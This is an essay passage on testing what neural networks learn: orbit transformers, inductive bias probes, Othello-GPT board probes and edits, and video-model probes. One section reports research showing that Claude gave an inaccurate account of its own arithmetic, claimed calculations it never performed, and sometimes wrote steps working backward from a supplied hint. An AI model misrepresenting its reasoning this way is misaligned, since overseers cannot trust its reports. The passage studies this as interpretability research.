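Further training can also serve as a test of what a network has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied it to planetary motion. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict the planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

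F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the law behind them.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

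The researchers then trained the network further to output forces. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the other mass. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

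The strange formulas mean only that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. A program of this kind will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the network need not be calculating cosines of cosines.

The test of strength also had a weakness. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions reveal very little about that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two true force values from each test system. They avoided it in the test on our own solar system by scaling the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which cancels out the masses. The poor predictions in that test are therefore the better evidence.

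### The inductive bias probe

A network could fail on forces for reasons specific to that task, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its examples would allow several. The probe trains copies of a network on many small sets of made-up labels that depend only on the state of the world, then checks whether the copies label new cases according to that state.

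In a simple example, a counter starts on square 1 of a two-square board, and the network receives a list of its moves.

| Moves | Final square |
|---|---|
| Stay | 1 |
| Right, left | 1 |
| Right | 2 |
| Right, left, right | 2 |

In each round, the tester randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each square, trains a fresh copy of the network on the labels for "right" and "right, left", and then has it label all four sequences. If the network generalises by final square, it will give "right, left, right" the same label as "right". If it generalises by whether there is one move or several, it will give "right, left, right" the same label as "right, left", although the counter ends on a different square.

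The probe has two scores. One is how often sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and the other is how often sequences that end on different squares get different labels. Averaged over the four possible assignments, three kinds of network would score as follows:

| How the network generalises | Same square, same label | Different squares, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| By final square | 1 | 0.5 |
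| By one move or several | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even a network that generalises by final square scores 0.5 in the last column, because half of the assignments give both squares the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that a perfect result is 1. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect score on the first.

The researchers ran the probe on boards of two to five squares. The networks did well on the smallest boards and worse as the number of squares grew. On the five-square board, a transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but its rescaled scores were only 0.48 and 0.68.

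For the orbit network, the made-up labels were numbers calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. After training on these labels, the network often gave similar outputs for systems in very different states, and different outputs for systems in nearly the same state. The probe is still a behavioural test, because it doesn't examine the network's internal activity. It provides evidence the original predictions could not, but a bad result might be partly due to the extra training.

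Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. Multiplying one known value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives the constant needed to calculate all the others, but most of the results were poor. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models may have known Newton's law and failed to recognise that it applied.

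### A Kepler network and a Newton network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. Before training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501, and it learned such relationships only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's internal codes for the intervals, the best fit had an R² of 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which a network cannot calculate accurately from inaccurate positions.

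Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they added small random errors to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network received.

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws. If **r**(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is a short time step, the next position is approximately

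**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t) Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration **a** due to gravity. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2, in units that make the acceleration 1. Without gravity, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

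With a longer history, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. To find out which quantities the networks had computed, Liu and colleagues probed the networks' internal activity for the force and the measurements of the ellipse. The table shows approximate R² values.

| Past positions in the input | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

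The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from the last two positions. A researcher who assumed that the more accurate network had discovered forces would therefore be wrong. The same could happen with a stacking benchmark, where a large set of good heuristics might score higher than a rough model of the physics.

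The two networks' outputs are similar but not identical, so a well-chosen behavioural test might tell them apart, unlike the systems in Block's case, which no question could distinguish. If something knocked the planet into a new orbit, a network that used only the last two positions would have all the information it needed after two new positions, while most of the points available to the ellipse network would still come from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the force network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

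The names "Newton" and "Kepler" also overstate the difference the probes found between the networks. Once the mass of the sun is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its ellipse, so a network that encodes either could compute the other. Each network encoded the other's quantities fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9. They differed in precision, with the probe for force missing about 10% of the variation in the Kepler network and 0.1% in the Newton network. The researchers also did not alter the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so the network may encode the force without using it.

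### A language model's account of its own method

An apparently simpler way to find out how a language model reached an answer is to ask it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a sum with what they could trace inside the Anthropic model. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools.

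Researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside a language model as it added 36 and 59. One was approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two calculations gave 95. The researchers found the same parts at work when the model did the sum in the conversation where it explained its answer.

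They also tested the last-digit part while the model was completing a journal article reference and had to work out the year from the volume number. When they replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with activity for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model used that part of the mechanism, and for more than plain sums.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual calculation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through weight changes that made correct totals more likely, without human explanations to guide them.

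The model's account was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers did not find any carrying. Their method captures only part of the model's computation, and gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could have missed something. They did find another route to the answer, which the model's account left out.

Wrong answers might not reveal the difference either. A person who forgot to carry the 1 would answer 85. The model would also answer 85 if its approximate total were 89 instead of 92, because 85 is the nearest number ending in 5.

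A model's description of its method can also be accurate. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that when Claude wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to write steps that led to that answer. The written steps can look equally convincing to a reader in all three cases.

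Claude described carrying the 1 after it had answered 95, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, but the hint example shows that they may still misrepresent how the model chose it.

GPT-4 included reasons in its stacking instructions, for example that spacing out the eggs would spread the weight. The reasons are sensible, and probably the ones a person would give. GPT-4 could have calculated how the weight would be distributed, or learned from human advice that the phrase "spread the weight" often goes with fragile things. The reasons are more detailed evidence than a bare list of objects, because there are more ways to get them wrong, but they don't show which of these processes produced the answer.

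Researchers could test GPT-4's stated reason by replacing the laptop with a sheet of paper, which is too light to require spacing out the eggs. If GPT-4 still recommended spacing them out to spread the weight, it would seem to be repeating a phrase it associates with eggs. If it dropped the advice, its answers would be consistent with its stated reason, but a heuristic about heavy and light objects could produce the same change. To find out which process GPT-4 used, researchers would need the kind of access to its internal activity that Lindsey and colleagues had to Claude's.

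## What inspecting a model's internals adds

At each layer, a neural network holds a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers for every piece of its input. If GPT-4 represented the fragility of eggs, a researcher could not tell just by looking at the numbers. Researchers therefore use probes to find out what information the numbers carry, and interventions to find out whether the network uses it.

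### How a probe works

To train a probe for fragility, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Give the network many sentences about objects, some fragile and some sturdy, and record its activity at one layer.
2. Fit a predictor that turns the recorded numbers into "fragile" or "sturdy", leaving the network itself unchanged.
3. Test the predictor on new sentences.

The most common predictor is linear. It multiplies each of the n recorded numbers h by a fitted weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

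score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

A positive score counts as "fragile". A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns than a linear one. But the more computation the probe can do, the less its success shows about the network being probed.

High accuracy can be misleading even with a linear probe. A probe with 3,000 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 1,000 sentences, including a random one. One control is to give each object a random label, so that eggs might count as sturdy and hammers as fragile, then train and test the probe again. If it still does well on the test sentences, it has probably memorised a label for each object, which it can do when the same objects appear in the training and test sentences.

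Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Random weights still turn different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe can often recover some information from those patterns. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network can be due to training.

Researchers also need to check whether the quantity can be read directly from the input, as fragility can from the word "eggs". The weight resting on the eggs after several sentences describing how objects are stacked would be a better target, because it can't be read from any single word.

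A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is present in the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly.

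### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the network that learned to produce legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone, is the best-known case in which researchers both tested a model's behaviour and inspected its internals. A move in Othello must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours. The list of moves shows where the discs are, but their colours have to be worked out, because a disc can change colour several times in a game.

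Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each tile was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. At the best layer, a linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network.

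The gap between the two kinds of probe turned out to come from the question the researchers had asked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. To see why this matters, let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when

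m × t = 1,

and white when the product is −1. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of m and t separates the two cases. The network had the board in a simple form all along, but researchers looking for colours could find it only with a more powerful probe.

Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity until their probe classified one disc on the board as the opposite colour, and let the network make its next prediction. They had to repeat the edit at each subsequent layer, because those layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which still reflected the original board.

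If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Measured against the edited board, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that could never arise in legal play, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have included these boards, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them.

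Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. They added a fixed list of numbers that shifted the network's representation of a tile towards "mine" or "yours", with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also make the network treat an occupied tile as empty, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Other networks seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, although similar features are evidence of what the models encode more than of what they use.

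Even in Othello-GPT, the internal board representation only partly explains how the network predicts legal moves. From about the 30th move onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which would not happen if the network always worked out the board first. Most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. But when the researchers edited the board representation in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still followed the edits, with only 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves and still uses the board when others are available.

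### What the network carries over to new tasks

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its next move, but not that it will rely on the board when it learns something else. Vafa and colleagues tested this with their inductive bias probe. They used made-up labels that depended only on the board, so two lists of moves that led to the same board always had the same label.

The Othello transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.70 for labelling identical boards alike and 0.62 for labelling different boards differently. The researchers suspected it was grouping boards by their legal moves, since quite different boards can allow the same moves. When two boards differed but had the same legal moves, the transformer scored 0.46 for telling them apart, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves also differed. The other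 four types of network they tested showed the same bias.

They found further evidence when they trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves. One would expect such errors from the networks' earlier training on predicting moves alone, which would not have penalised a mistake that left the legal moves unchanged.

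The low scores are weak evidence that the network failed to learn the board. All the test sequences came from the first ten moves of games that led to a single chosen board. A transformer with no Othello training scored higher, at 0.71 and 0.84, when given the same made-up labels. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that learning Othello made the network worse at telling boards apart.

A larger test by Vafa and colleagues points the other way. They trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board. One that had already learned to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Legal moves reveal little about which colour has more discs, so the pretrained transformer must have carried over something about the discs themselves.

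The results of the edits and the inductive bias probe are compatible. A network may compute the colour of every disc in its middle layers and the legal moves in its last layers, and further training on a few examples may mostly affect the last layers. If so, the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but that representation has less influence on how the network generalises.

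### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside language models makes it hard to maintain that the models only imitate patterns in text. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each tied to a form of internal organisation.

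- *Conceptual understanding*: one internal feature responds to the many different ways in which the same thing can appear.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the network connects features into facts and keeps track of them as they change.
- *Principled understanding*: a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which became active in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in different languages. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board fits the description of state-of-the-world understanding, because the network updates it with every move.

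Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking as evidence of principled understanding. In grokking, a network that keeps training long after it has memorised its training examples abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. The network's internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as one would expect if a rule were replacing a long list of cases.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does not show that a model represents the bridge, because any system that predicts text efficiently must contain states that correlate with whatever the text is about. They reply that a representation must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour, as Yetman requires, and that the forced activation demonstrates such a role. This is a fair reply to the charge of mere correlation. But the feature was forced to ten times its normal maximum, which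 is far outside ordinary operation, and the experiment shows mainly that the feature can make the model write about the bridge. The Othello edits are better evidence because they made the model produce the particular moves that each new board allowed.

Connecting things in this way also may not amount to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi argued that someone could track every domino in a machine that tests for primes and still miss why one domino never falls. That objection applies to state-of-the-world understanding, and capturing the reason would require principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that the result would be the same as human understanding, and they stress that language models run several mechanisms side by side, including memorised text and crude heuristics.

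Even if a model contains a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding, it may answer a particular stacking question using a different mechanism. Researchers would have to trace that answer, or others like it, to find out which mechanism produced it.

### Position and contact in a video generator

Physical tasks are harder to study than Othello because a physical scene is harder to describe than a board of 64 tiles. A simulator helps by recording exactly where every object is. In *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) used one to make 5,000 short videos of objects falling, bouncing and colliding. They examined Wan 2.2, a network that generates videos by gradually removing noise.

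They added noise to the simulated videos, ran them through Wan and recorded its activity in the part of the picture that each object occupied. They probed this activity for the object's position and for whether the object was touching anything. The table shows scores averaged over 30 layers and five noise levels. The position score is R², and the contact score is the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random case of contact above a random case without contact. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

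| Network | Position, linear probe | Position, non-linear probe | Contact, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Wan | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Wan, further trained on the simulated videos | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the position scores fell to about 0 and the contact scores to about 0.5, so the probes were not succeeding by memorising. The untrained network is a more informative control, because a non-linear probe could read position from it with an R² of 0.77. The input video already shows where the object is, so reporting only Wan's 0.88 would overstate what training contributed. The linear probe shows more clearly what training added.

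The probes could not reliably recover an object's velocity, orientation or rotation. Wan may still have information about motion, because it processes all the frames together and could get an object's speed by comparing positions at different times. Each probe used data from only one moment.

To test whether Wan uses position, Jain and Wu removed the directions in its activity that carried it. If h is the activity and the columns of B are the position directions, the edited activity is

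h − BBᵀh,

which leaves everything else in h unchanged. On average, this removed about 34 of 3,072 dimensions. Wan's error at its basic task of removing noise rose by 0.60. Removing the same number of random directions raised it by only 0.01, and removing directions that accounted for as much of the variation in activity raised it by 0.02. The effect was larger than in either control for all 100 videos they tested.

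This is good evidence that Wan uses position, but the result is unsurprising, because a network could hardly redraw a moving object without using its location. The finding is also less specific than the one for Othello. Removing the position information shows only that Wan needs it. An edit that shifted the ball's encoded position ten centimetres to the left, and made Wan draw the ball there, would show that the network uses the information as position.

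Representing an object's position also did not ensure that Wan moved it correctly. When Wan continued 100 other scenes from their first frame, the typical error in an object's position was 2.64 times the distance that objects should have moved. Some of this is measurement error, because another network estimated depth from the generated videos. Further training on the simulated videos reduced the error to 2.11 times that distance.

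### Why the same edit can matter in one case and not in another

An edit tests a network only on the inputs the researchers choose. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied small networks that received the positions and velocities of objects over eight frames and predicted the next eight. In some sequences the objects moved freely, in some they collided, and in others one was temporarily hidden. Liu and Chen kept labels such as "collision" out of the input so that the probes could not read them back.

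The researchers then suppressed the directions in the networks' activity associated with contact. This most clearly affected predictions around a collision. Testing only freely moving objects might have led them to conclude that the networks did not use information about contact. Suppressing the directions associated with hidden objects also affected predictions when an object was hidden for a long time, but comparisons with control directions gave mixed results.

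The same difficulty arises when a model has more than one way of reaching an answer. Suppose a language model represents weight but also follows the rule "flat things low". If it has to stack a flat, heavy paving stone and a small vase, weight and the rule both favour putting the stone at the bottom. Editing the model's representation of the stone's weight might then change nothing, because the rule would still put the stone there. With a flat box of meringues and a full bucket of sand, the rule favours putting the box at the bottom and weight favours the bucket, so the same kind of edit could reverse the answer. Testing an edit on one pair of objects therefore cannot establish that the model never uses weight or that it always does.

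Edits can also fail because of the method. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied a network that tracked two colliding objects with 192 internal numbers. The researchers edited these numbers once, along four directions, to change one object's velocity. The network then ran for 12 steps without further help, and its predictions followed a simulator's path for the new velocity. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for whether they had changed only what was intended. The network presumably had some information about position, since it could hardly predict collisions without it, but this kind of edit could not isolate that information.

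Othello-GPT reads lists of moves, Wan generates video, and the collision networks receive coordinates. Success in inspecting any of these models does not show that a language model represents weight or support when asked in words about a stack.

Minimal pairs would be a natural way to study that question. A researcher could ask a language model about the box of meringues and the bucket, and then about a box of floor tiles and the bucket. If the model puts the bucket under the meringues but on top of the tiles, the researcher could take the activity that encodes the meringues' fragility and insert it while the model reads about the tiles. If the model uses fragility to decide the order, it should now put the bucket at the bottom, even though the prompt is still about tiles. Inserting activity that encodes the colour of the box should make no difference. The researcher would have to repeat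 the test with other objects, because the inserted activity might also have encoded the word "meringues".

### Hidden knowledge or a badly set threshold

Researchers sometimes find that a probe can read the right answer from a model's internal activity when the model gives the wrong one, and conclude that the model has knowledge its answers don't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines how much of this knowledge is really hidden.

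In one study, researchers gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe of the model's internal activations was right 89.8% of the time on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

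Judged by its answers, the model could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But the researchers also compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers, with the same kind of score as in the car-wash distance tests:

s = log P(YES) − log P(NO).

The model answers "YES" whenever its score s is above 0. Valid conclusions usually scored higher than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, so the model's output did distinguish them. But all 1,200 scores were above 0, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model answered "YES" to every conclusion, valid or invalid.

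| Method, with Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 50.0% |
| Its YES–NO scores, with a better threshold | 81.0% |
| Its answers after four worked examples | 81.4% |
| Linear probe | 89.8% |
| Its answers after long written reasoning | 90.2% |

Villuri and colleagues chose the better threshold using other logical structures, so they did not fit it to the test problems. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. The examples moved the average score to almost exactly 0 but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. Most of what the probe seemed to reveal was therefore available without looking inside the model.

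The remaining gap was smaller in larger models. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the YES–NO scores. The 8B model gave fewer correct answers than the 4B model (84.8% against 93.2%), largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Applying a fitted threshold to its YES–NO scores gave 94.2% correct.

The probe's performance also depended partly on the wording of the conclusions. When the researchers removed the premises, which are needed to judge validity, a probe could still pick out the valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817. Many invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. When the invalid conclusions were plausible sentences with the roles of two things swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe had picked up some information about whether the conclusions followed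 from the premises.

A second task avoided this problem. The model read a series of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and had to judge a statement about the final position. A wrong position is as plausible as a right one, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.5. When the input included two or three moves, the YES–NO scores had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had an AUC of 0.704, so the model had information that its output mostly didn't use. With four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.581, which suggests that the model had mostly lost track of the position.

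These are small models and artificial tasks, but the comparison is useful for other models and tasks too. In the car-wash experiments, a model that always answers "drive", even when the errand is to buy a gift card, might still assign "drive" a much higher probability when the car is needed than when it isn't. Anyone with access to the probabilities could check this before training a probe. If the probabilities differ, the model contains information about the errand that its answers don't show. If they are the same but a probe can still distinguish the errands, the probe has found information that doesn't affect the output, at least for that question.

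### Why internal evidence still needs behaviour

Because a network's activity is unlabelled, researchers have to decide what to look for before they can train a probe, and the same activity may fit several descriptions. In Othello-GPT, researchers could decode both "black" and "mine", and Vafa and colleagues point out that ordinary probes cannot show which of several readable descriptions a network uses. Nanda and colleagues had reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" because edits along those directions changed the predicted moves in the right way. This evidence depends on behaviour, since without the predicted moves the edits would only have shown that changing some activations changes others.

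Researchers also need to check which inputs activate a feature. A feature that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the Anthropic researchers had to check that the feature they found was strongly active only when the input concerned that particular bridge. A feature for fragility would need similar checks. If it responded to eggs, meringues and light bulbs, it could stand for fragile things, lightweight things or things that people tell each other to handle with care.

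Questions about varied objects can separate these possibilities. A cast-iron stove is heavy and sturdy, a marble statue is heavy and fragile, and a cushion is light and sturdy. If the feature is active for the statue but not for the cushion, it does not stand for lightness. A researcher could then increase the feature's activation while the model answers a question about where to put a box of floor tiles in a stack. If the model moves the tiles to the top, it is treating them as fragile. If it leaves them at the bottom and only adds a warning to be careful, the feature is more closely tied to how people write about fragile things than to what can bear a load.
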